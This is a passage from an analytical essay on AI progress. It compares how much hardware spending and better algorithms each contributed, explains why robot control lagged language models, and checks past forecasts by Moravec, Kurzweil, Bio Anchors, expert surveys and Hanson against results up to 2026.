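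Language models fit this pattern if "hardware" means all the compute that developers used. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is two-thirds of the total gain, and the 3,360-fold gain from methods is the rest. But chips whose price-performance doubles every two and a half years improve only 21-fold in that time, which is about an eighth of the total on the same scale. Most of the extra compute came from larger budgets and longer runs.

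Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computing, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. He drew this rule from the histories of chess, Go, speech and vision, where researchers had repeatedly built such knowledge into their programs. This helped the programs at first but later limited their progress. The lesson was bitter because much of the researchers' expertise came to look like wasted effort.

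Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied the same year in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems also depended on human insight, but in less obvious ways. For instance, the networks that transformed image recognition work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose and label the training data. Brooks added that computing was no longer getting cheaper as reliably as before.

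The language results partly support each of them. The biggest gain came from a general design that makes good use of more compute, as Sutton would expect. But people had to invent that design, and by the estimate above, a developer who stayed with the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match it in 2023. If Patel and Han are right, much of the later progress came from people working out which text to leave out of the training data. Still, testing methods with more compute may be the only way to find out which ones scale well.

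### How long can spending keep growing?

Spending supplied most of the growth in compute, so the trend depends on whether developers can keep paying for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total is approximate because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Revenue growth may have begun to slow within the year, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

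The revenue figures help explain how spending could grow so fast, but they are not evidence about algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

That pace can't last indefinitely. According to calculations by You and Bye, AI revenue would match the world economy in about six years if it tripled every year. Training runs would become hard to fund at around the same time. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If costs then grew 3.5-fold a year, one run would cost $150 billion in 2031 and $1.8 trillion in 2033, about 17 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026.

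Developers will probably soon stop gaining from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Beyond that length, a developer would do better by starting later with newer chips and methods. Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

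The supply of chips is another limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the share of that supply each run needs will double every year once runs stop getting longer. At that rate, the share would rise from 5% to 100% in just over four years. Power is a problem too. The supercomputer study projects that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the largest AI data centres in late 2026 are approaching one gigawatt.

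Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030. Expecting the cost of a single training run to keep growing 3.5-fold a year until then already requires a lot of optimism about revenue, and that growth will almost certainly have to slow in the early 2030s.

If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. At 1.49-fold a year, it would take four years to grow as much as it recently has in one. Under the scaling law with b at 0.093, avoidable error would fall by less than 4% a year instead of 14%. Better methods could make up some of the difference, but progress on them would probably slow too if the most valuable ones help only at larger scales.

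## Why did robot control fall behind language understanding?

Hardware alone cannot explain why robot control fell behind, because robot developers could buy the same chips as language-model developers, and Google, Nvidia and Meta have built both language models and robot-control models. Researchers have attributed the lag to evolution, a shortage of data, small training runs and the physical difficulty of handling objects. In 2026, language models that nobody had tuned for robots began to outscore specialised robot policies, which provided a new test of these explanations.

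### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that the senses and movement had evolved for a billion years, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are therefore much better at seeing and moving than at reasoning, so only reasoning feels hard to them.

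In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) developed this into a more careful argument. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each holding two bits because it is one of four letters, for a total of roughly 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one byte for the strength of each, that is 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much as the genome holds. The genome is therefore too small to specify those strengths. It has room for the brain's layout, its rules for learning and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

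Erdil then estimates how much computation that learning takes. Each synapse fires 1 to 100 times a second, so the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Over the billion seconds before a person turns 30, that comes to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI puts the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶, and language models also train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a machine has more computation and data than a person but still does worse at a task, its learning methods must be worse, so for some tasks evolution has produced better methods than engineers have.

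Erdil expects natural selection to have improved humans most at old tasks that mattered a great deal for survival, because selection is slow and requires a strong advantage. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but being good at it brought little benefit while everyone else was bad at it. AI should therefore master a task earlier if natural selection did little to improve humans at it, and if developers have more data on it than a person encounters in a lifetime.

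Moravec's description of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain also needs correcting, because the genome is too small to pass on much experience of the world. But it could pass on some finished motor skills. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a robot's walking controller can be a network of under a million numbers, which would fit in a megabyte. Evolution may therefore have produced ready-made movements as well as good ways of learning them. Erdil's conclusion that movement is hard to reproduce holds in both cases, but the size of the genome does not prove it.

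### Was the paradox ever tested?

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it reflects which problems researchers find interesting. Researchers rarely discuss the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, or the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts.

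Suppose there are 100 tasks that are easy for both people and machines, 100 that are hard for both, 100 that are easy only for people and 100 that are easy only for machines. Across all 400, knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. But someone who looks only at the last 200 will find that every task that is easy for one is hard for the other.

The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when machines became much better at recognising objects. The main ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec published his book. The reasoning programs he admired worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, so even in 1988 reasoning in general was not easy for machines.

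Defenders of the paradox can reply by choosing tasks for reasons unrelated to AI, such as what people are paid to do. Erdil came close to this in December 2024 when he predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before car repair, plumbing and surgery. Two years later, that order has held. Models complete software tasks that take people many hours, while no robot can assemble unfamiliar flat-pack furniture. The objection about selection applies much less to Erdil's prediction because he made it in advance and about whole occupations.

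However, the order in which machines gained skills doesn't show that evolution is the reason, because developers also have far more data on programming than on plumbing. The two explanations have to be compared on skills where they make different predictions. Vision is ancient, but machines caught up at recognising objects once they had millions of labelled photographs and chips fast enough to train on them. Walking is ancient too, but simulators can supply plenty of practice, and *Can robotics take off like GenAI* (Lambert, 2023) listed four-legged walking among the recent successes of learning by trial and error. Designing a good research evaluation is a very new skill in evolutionary terms, but there are few examples with a clear right answer, and models still do it badly. The amount of available data explains all three cases better than evolution does, though three cases are a small sample.

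### The shortage of robot data

Lambert noted that developers can collect text from the internet but mostly have to create robot data themselves. They therefore have far more text than robot data. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and a token is a word or part of one. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which implies about 16 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 780 million hours to read them.

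The largest robot dataset with a published size is far smaller than the text used to train Llama. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that the company Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 model in 2025 on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data, about ten times as much as any earlier project. Reading Llama's training text would take nearly 3,000 times as long. This comparison is rough, because an hour of robot data includes video and joint positions, much of it repetitive.

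Cost alone would not rule out a collection as large as Llama's. Suppose an operator costs $20 an hour, and a $130,000 robot that works 20 hours a day for three years adds another $6 an hour. Recording 780 million hours would then cost about $20 billion, roughly twice what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Finishing within a year would take around 107,000 robots, almost three times as many humanoids as manufacturers shipped in the year to that quarter. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows whether that many hours would be enough or would contain the right information.

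Each source of robot data leaves something out:

| Source | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | A robot's exact movements, with camera images | Most information about touch and force |
| Simulation | Cheap practice with full records | Accurate friction and contact |
| Video of people | Great variety of tasks and places | Forces, and the matching robot movements |
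| Robots steered by language models | Exact movements without a human operator | Tasks the model cannot yet do |

In remote operation, a person steers the robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times. According to Benjie Holson, who devised the household challenges for robots, the operator feels little or no force, can do little with the robot's fingers beyond opening and closing them, and works to a precision of about one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding a towel, but a robot that copies the operator has the same limits.

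Simulation removes the cost of the operator, but it is least accurate where objects touch. The newsletter writer ameliakmichael explains that friction is hard to simulate accurately, so laboratories usually add real data for delicate handling. Video shows real contact, but a program has to estimate which robot actions would produce the same result. Figure trained a robot to navigate using only video of people, though it recorded the video for that purpose and built the robot's movement control from other data. Figure's tests in strangers' homes showed that recorded human behaviour can also help with chores.

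*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) studies the newest option, which is to let a language model steer the robot and train a smaller, faster policy on the results. This isn't cheap yet. When GPT-6 Astra steered a real robot through assembly tasks, the model fees were about $28 an hour, more than the assumed wage of a human operator.

More data seems to improve robot control. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, reviewed 198 papers and found that robot performance improves as a power law with data, model size and compute, as it does for language. The Toyota Research Institute took a broadly trained model, trained it further on particular tasks, and compared it with specialist models trained on one task each. Rivière and Denain report that the broadly trained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks across 1,800 real and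 47,000 simulated attempts.

### Training compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest robotic manipulation models used about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields. Training compute for robot models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, so a hundredfold gap equals about three years of growth. The gap between individual models can be larger, as with Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, about 1/860 of the total for Grok 4.

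Even these figures overstate how much computation has gone into training for robot control, because many robot policies start from a model already trained on text and images, and Epoch AI counts that earlier training as well. Only about 10²³ of GR00T-N1.5's operations were for robot-specific training, and Epoch AI knew of no larger amount among the models for which it could separate the two kinds of training.

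Epoch AI doubts that compute was the main constraint, because several of the laboratories behind the strongest robot policies also train much larger models. If more compute had been enough, they could have used it. Training a large model on few robot recordings brings little benefit, so small datasets kept training runs small.

Robot models are also limited in size because very large models respond too slowly to keep a humanoid balanced. Figure's Helix therefore pairs a slower language model with a small policy that acts 200 times a second. SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry, puts most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion parameters, compared with trillions for the largest language models.

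### Touch, hands and the cost of mistakes

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that developers were collecting the wrong data. Machines learned speech, images and text from huge collections, but only after engineers had decided how to represent each. Speech recognisers, for example, start from sound divided into short frames and frequency bands, a format that grew out of work on telephone networks. People had spent generations learning to record speech, pictures and writing so that others could use them at a distance. No comparable technology exists for touch, so there is no large archive of touch data to learn from.

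Brooks then showed how much people rely on touch. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long and fumbled repeatedly. Brooks concluded that robots would not learn human dexterity from video alone, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

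The match demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks because the woman had learned the task with touch and then suddenly lost that sense, whereas a robot could learn from the start to rely on other senses. When one of Brooks's readers made this point, he replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. Another reader mentioned a woman born without touch who lives independently. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag they can't see into. The expectation that robots need touch could also prove wrong, as a similar one about language did. Brooks acknowledges that nearly everyone, himself included, expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language well.

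Companies have replied mainly with results. Generalist AI claims that GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, reached an average success rate of 99% on several dexterous tasks in April 2026, up from 64%. It folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Physical Intelligence attempted Holson's challenges, which Brooks had cited as examples of what robots couldn't do, and succeeded about half the time using cameras alone. Rivière and Denain add that most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of special training data each. These results count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, that robots can't learn such tasks without touch. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks, which matter most for his claim about humanoids that can do any manual job.

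Robot hands are a separate obstacle. Most robots still use two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. A language model can run on any suitable computer, but better control of jointed fingers is of little use until someone builds durable ones.

Learning on real hardware is also slow. A language model can make a million bad guesses overnight, but if a robot's attempt and the tidying up afterwards take two minutes, one robot makes 720 attempts a day and needs almost four years for a million. Some mistakes end an attempt. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, models bumped a safe shut before they had filled it and squeezed a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Larger robots can do more harm, so a developer cannot let a humanoid fall over a million times. A humanoid twice as tall as another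 with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one while it walks.

### Language models without robot training

Part of the case for a separate robot problem was that better language models did not help much. Lambert wrote in 2023 that they would give robots basic reasoning about objects and directions but would not tell them how to drive their motors. By 2026 the strength of the general model mattered a great deal. *VIA* (2026) connected three OpenAI models of increasing ability to robots through the same software, and their success rates were 38%, 73% and 100%. (OpenAI may have included some robot data in their training. What is clear is that nobody tuned them for these robots.)

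*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) investigated where the ability comes from. On 20 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 20% of attempts when it had to work out every joint angle itself, and in 43% when it could use standard geometry software to calculate the angles. In a stronger set-up, sharper camera images raised its success rate from 65% to 83%, while its average error in judging an object's position fell from 14 centimetres to 9. The model seems to succeed mainly by working out where the gripper should go, while ordinary software does most of what Lambert thought language models could not do.

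The evolutionary explanation does not easily account for this result. Judging where things are is a skill that evolved long ago, yet a general-purpose model learned it well enough to direct an arm. The perception half of Moravec's paradox therefore looks like a problem of data and scale, although an average error of nine centimetres is still poor by human standards.

The data explanation still holds for precise movement, which robot recordings seem to teach better than text and images do. Astra outperformed the trained policies overall on RoboDojo, but Zhang and colleagues found that it succeeded in only 4% of attempts at precision tasks, compared with 20% for one trained policy. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra completed only 11% of tasks that required exact alignment and combined turning and sliding.

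The two kinds of training can also be combined. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) let Astra correct movements proposed by a far smaller trained policy. The policy's movements went through unchanged in 86% of control steps.

Compute now looks more important than it did in 2025. A small robot policy could not make good use of a hundred times more compute, because it had too little robot data. A general-purpose model can use that compute to train on text and images, and some of the resulting ability carries over to robot control. If this explanation is right, part of what looked like a shortage of robot data was a shortage of general ability in small models.

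The physical limits have changed least. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could use readings from touch sensors to correct its movements, so a model can use touch even without robot training. But on a real robot it succeeded in only 40% of attempts, and its problems included unsafe grips and movements the arm could not carry out. Wu and colleagues expect skilled finger work, walking and touch to require more than the ability to judge positions. Most of the successes so far came from arms with simple grippers, so Brooks's claim about human-like hands remains largely untested.

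## How did forecasts based on these rates turn out?

Some forecasters predicted when machine intelligence would arrive by extending the steep, regular curve of progress in hardware. Others started from language or robot hands and relied mostly on a sense that progress was slow. Enough of their predicted dates have passed or are now near for us to check both approaches.

### From the retina to the 2020s

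Moravec began his 1998 forecast with the retina, because engineers had already written robot vision programs that did similar work. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes:

1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

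The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Scaling up by that factor gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain, which Moravec writes as 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer while playing. That is a thirtieth of his estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

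Moravec then used the price curve to estimate a date, reasoning that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The latest computer in his data, a 1997 PC, delivered 119 MIPS per $1,000, so price-performance had to improve 840,000-fold, or just under 20 doublings. He put the doubling time at two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, starting from 1997, $1,000 would buy enough computing power in 2036, 2026 and 2017 respectively. Moravec expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

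The brain estimate was much less certain than the curve. In a comment on the essay, Anders Sandberg noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was 10 to 100 times too low, but a smaller ratio would make it too high. Sandberg also counted signals between columns of cells in the cortex, which gave 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count, since evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. The lowest and highest of these estimates differ 10,000-fold, which is only about 13 doublings, or 20 years if each takes 18 months.

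### Did the hardware arrive?

By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1,400 billion bit-operations per second. A thousand dollars in 1998 had the buying power of about $2,000 in 2025, enough for some 350 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 3.5 times what Moravec said a brain needed. This comparison makes his forecast look better than it was, because it counts peak arithmetic on very short numbers and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Still, being within a factor of ten after 27 years is a good result for an extrapolation.

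Moravec's forecast for memory did much worse. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected memory and speed to keep growing together. At late-2022 prices, 100 terabytes of disk storage would cost about $1,400, but disks take hours to read. The same amount of high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, would cost $2.4 million to $4.4 million at the prices expected for 2027. The error has mattered less than it might have because language models need far less memory than he allowed. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fits in one terabyte.

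Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known forecaster of this kind, extended the same curve more steeply. In Scientific American he wrote that computer speed per unit cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he was writing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for one brain, would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent by about 2037. Those dates imply that price-performance doubles every ten months, twice as fast as it has for AI chips.

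In late 2025, $1,000 in 2005 dollars bought about 1/35 of the computing power in Kurzweil's target, again measured in 8-bit operations. At the current rate of improvement, chips will reach the target in about nine more years. Moravec's forecast came closer mainly because his estimate of the brain's computing power was 100 times lower.

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument behind Kurzweil's most famous date, 2045. He projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. A year's purchases would therefore provide 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much. These steps establish only an amount of computing and leave unstated the assumption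 that intelligence comes with it.

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. A machine passed an easier version in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute chats. Kurzweil had a much longer test in mind.

Kurzweil's broader record is poor. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers rated 105 predictions he made in 1999 and judged more than half strongly wrong. In an earlier assessment, his predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong. The trends had more time to show over twenty years than over ten, but his assumptions about how people would use the technology also had more time to go wrong.

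### Hardware and the programs to run on it

A fast computer still needs a program. Włodzisław Duch, another commenter on Moravec's essay, recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project of the 1980s had promised huge numbers of logical inferences per second and that little had come of it. The economist Robin Hanson objected more sharply. He argued that Moravec's examples, such as chess and handwriting recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed limited progress there. They had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and there was no reason to expect faster chips to supply it.

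Moravec replied that ample computing power makes the programs easier to find, and gave the example of reading printed text. In the late 1980s, on computers of about 10 MIPS, programmers built detectors for parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way, which replaced part of the programmer's work. Moravec added that AI had never had a fair trial, because AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines and had about 1 MIPS each from 1960 to 1990, while general computing power grew 100,000-fold.

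Hanson asked whether it would then make sense to dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would have enough computing power in year 20. Dismissing half of them would pay for machines twice as fast and bring the date forward to year 19. Keeping only ten would bring it forward to year 14, but he doubted that ten people could make enough attempts to find the programs in that time. Even on Moravec's account, the price of hardware sets the earliest possible date, and people still have to search for the programs.

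Researchers attributed much of AI's progress to hardware. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if computing costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold. The median answer was 50% less. The median was the same for a decade with half as much progress in algorithms.

Language has mostly gone Moravec's way. The knowledge that Hanson's researchers hoped to enter by hand is in modern models because the models learned it from text, which took enormous amounts of computing. (People also had to invent the transformer, and the text had to exist.)

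Moravec expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough for a robot to find objects in a cluttered bin, and home computers reached roughly that speed by about 2005. But Brooks (2018) wrote in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* that warehouses still needed people to pick items off shelves and pack them. He had programmed a robot arm with two sliding parallel fingers at Stanford in 1977, and his company was selling a gripper with the same basic design forty years later. Faster processors had helped robots much more with finding objects than with grasping them.

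### From brain speed to training compute

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS was his estimate of the speed needed to run a mind. He expected larger computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful, to train the programs before robots received copies. He was right to separate training from running, but his estimate of the computing needed for training was far too low. At 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second, a computer would need about 100 years to train GPT-3 and 160,000 years to train Grok 4.

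Later forecasters therefore asked when developers could afford to train such a system. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra first estimated the training compute that general machine intelligence would need, using several biological comparisons, or "anchors". Some started from the brain's computing speed and varied how far ahead a system must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another used all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors, then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when a training run of that size would become affordable. The central estimate was in the 2050s. In 2022, Cotra moved it to about 2040.

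The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with what has happened since. The projections for spending and chip prices were close. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which was assumed to be 30% a year but was measured at 200%, a tripling each year. By the essay's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold forecast by Cotra's approach and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson.

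Small differences in a growth rate add up over such a distance. If general machine intelligence needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, then:

at 3.6-fold a year: log 10¹² / log 3.6 = 22 years

at 10.7-fold a year: log 10¹² / log 10.7 = 12 years

Cotra's date was later than the one this simple sum gives because she expected growth in spending to slow. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

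Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. The report then assumed slower progress for general intelligence, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow task with a clear score. The assumption was reasonable but wrong, and Cotra had warned that this part of the model had the least research behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the report for treating such inputs as single values instead of ranges, which made the final spread of dates too narrow.

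General machine intelligence has not arrived, so neither the 2050s date nor the recalculated date of 2030 can be judged yet. The essay instead compares the 2050s date with current opinion. Even the threefold rate is disputed. However, one part of the model has been tested, which is whether planning over seconds is enough for general intelligence. It clearly is not, because language models can already do most tasks that take people seconds.

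### Dated predictions for language and robots

Researchers in the 2016 survey also estimated how many years it would be before a well-funded laboratory had a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* converts the median answers into calendar years, several of which have now passed.

| Task | Median date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | About on time |
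| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | At least three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | About 26 years early |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Partly, about 40 years early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021 or 2022 | At least four years late |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2026 | No public demonstration |

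The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, against 90 for the best human entrant. AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures, but people usually chose the problems, so the theorem forecast has only partly come true. The laundry forecast was the most clearly over-optimistic. Robots fold uniform towels commercially, but in unfamiliar homes they are still several times slower than people.

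The exact forecast dates depend on how the researchers' answers are combined. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, averaged the researchers' whole probability distributions and forecast that AI would be able to write school essays in 2026, three years later than the median answer. AI could write them before then.

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 forecasts in February 2023. Ten of the tasks had become possible by then, and the experts had expected about nine. The forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long.

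The experts predicted the overall pace of progress much better than the order in which tasks would be achieved. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests they had some skill at telling fields apart. But giving every task a 28% chance, the experts' average, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as their actual score. This comparison slightly understates their skill because Levermore's rounding of the forecasts penalised them. He found that text and coding had progressed faster than they expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

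He had marked the school essay as not yet achieved. Thirteen days after his post, OpenAI released GPT-4, which earned the top grade on a US history exam for high-school students.

In a reply to Duch, Moravec predicted that robots would match a lizard's perception and movement by 2010. He set no test, so the prediction can't be scored exactly, but the robots of 2010 could not run, climb and catch insects as lizards do. His longer-term forecast was better on the order in which computers would acquire human skills than on the timing. He compared those skills to a landscape slowly flooding as computers improve, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills and hand-eye coordination, walking and social interaction on the peaks. Computers have become capable of theorem proving well before skilled manual work, as he expected, but they learned to converse sooner than his comparison implied.

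### Hanson's poll

*AI Progress Estimate* uses the reverse of Moravec's method. Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, estimated after a conference in 2012 that his own field, reasoning with probabilities, had come 5–10% of the distance to human level in 20 years. Over the next five years, he put the same question to experienced researchers he met. He asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, since anyone looking back can define a field around whatever happened to succeed.

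If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the time left is:

years left = 20 × (1 − f) / f

The table applies this to some of the answers, which AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects.

| Researcher and year | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
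| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. At these rates, language would reach human level around 2093 and grasping around 4000. In 2026, language would be 33% of the way there and grasping less than 2%. Nobody can measure the true percentages, but neither figure is believable. Language models now outscore experts on graduate-level science questions, although they still fall short of employers' standards on open-ended work. Warehouse robots pick varied goods at close to human speed.

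The biggest mistake was to assume a constant pace. If language covered 20% of the distance in its first 20 years and grasping covered 1%, then at a constant pace language would need 80 more years and grasping nearly 2,000. If the pace instead doubled every five years, a rate chosen only for illustration, the same answers would imply about 11 more years for language and 33 for grasping. The percentages turned out to be less useful than the remarks about acceleration. Dollar and Kautz had both told Hanson that progress was speeding up, and Legault had noticed it speeding up in the last five years.

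There was also no agreed scale for the percentages. Cardie and Kautz worked on the same subject, but their answers differed by a factor of two, which moves the forecast date by a century. The researchers in the 2016 survey were no more consistent. Their median answer put machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people 40 years away. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour, after a series of questions on particular jobs, the median was 90 years. Such machines would make full automation possible, so it makes little sense to expect them 50 years sooner.

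Hanson's sample was small too, at about 15 people. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, noted in a review of AI surveys that he had asked people he happened to meet.

In the 2016 survey, a larger group answered a similar question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates 107 of those answers and gets a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The same method gives 372 years for Hanson's sample. Differences in the researchers' experience explain much of the gap. Answers from researchers with under ten years in their field implied 24 more years, compared with 86 for those with at least ten years and 142 for the eight with at least 20.

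Veterans were averaging over slow decades before the newcomers joined the field. In the full group, 67% thought progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their time in it. If they were right, the newcomers' shorter record was the better guide to the current pace, although newcomers may have overrated recent work. Both groups' forecast dates are still in the future, but for language the earlier dates already look more accurate.

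### Davis and the plateau

In his 2012 essay, Davis argued from test results rather than a sense of distance. He wrote that programs for vision and language tend to plateau well below human ability, after which even small gains take months of work. He considered raising accuracy from 60% to 62% noteworthy and said a 10% improvement would be spectacular.

His examples came from leading conferences in 2010 and 2011. One program sorted pictures of birds into groups such as ducks, owls and songbirds, and was right about 40% of the time. Another extracted events from news articles. Given the sentence "Bob Cole was killed in France today", it had to report a death, with Bob Cole as the victim and France as the place. It scored 39% for assigning such roles, on a measure that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of correct answers it found.

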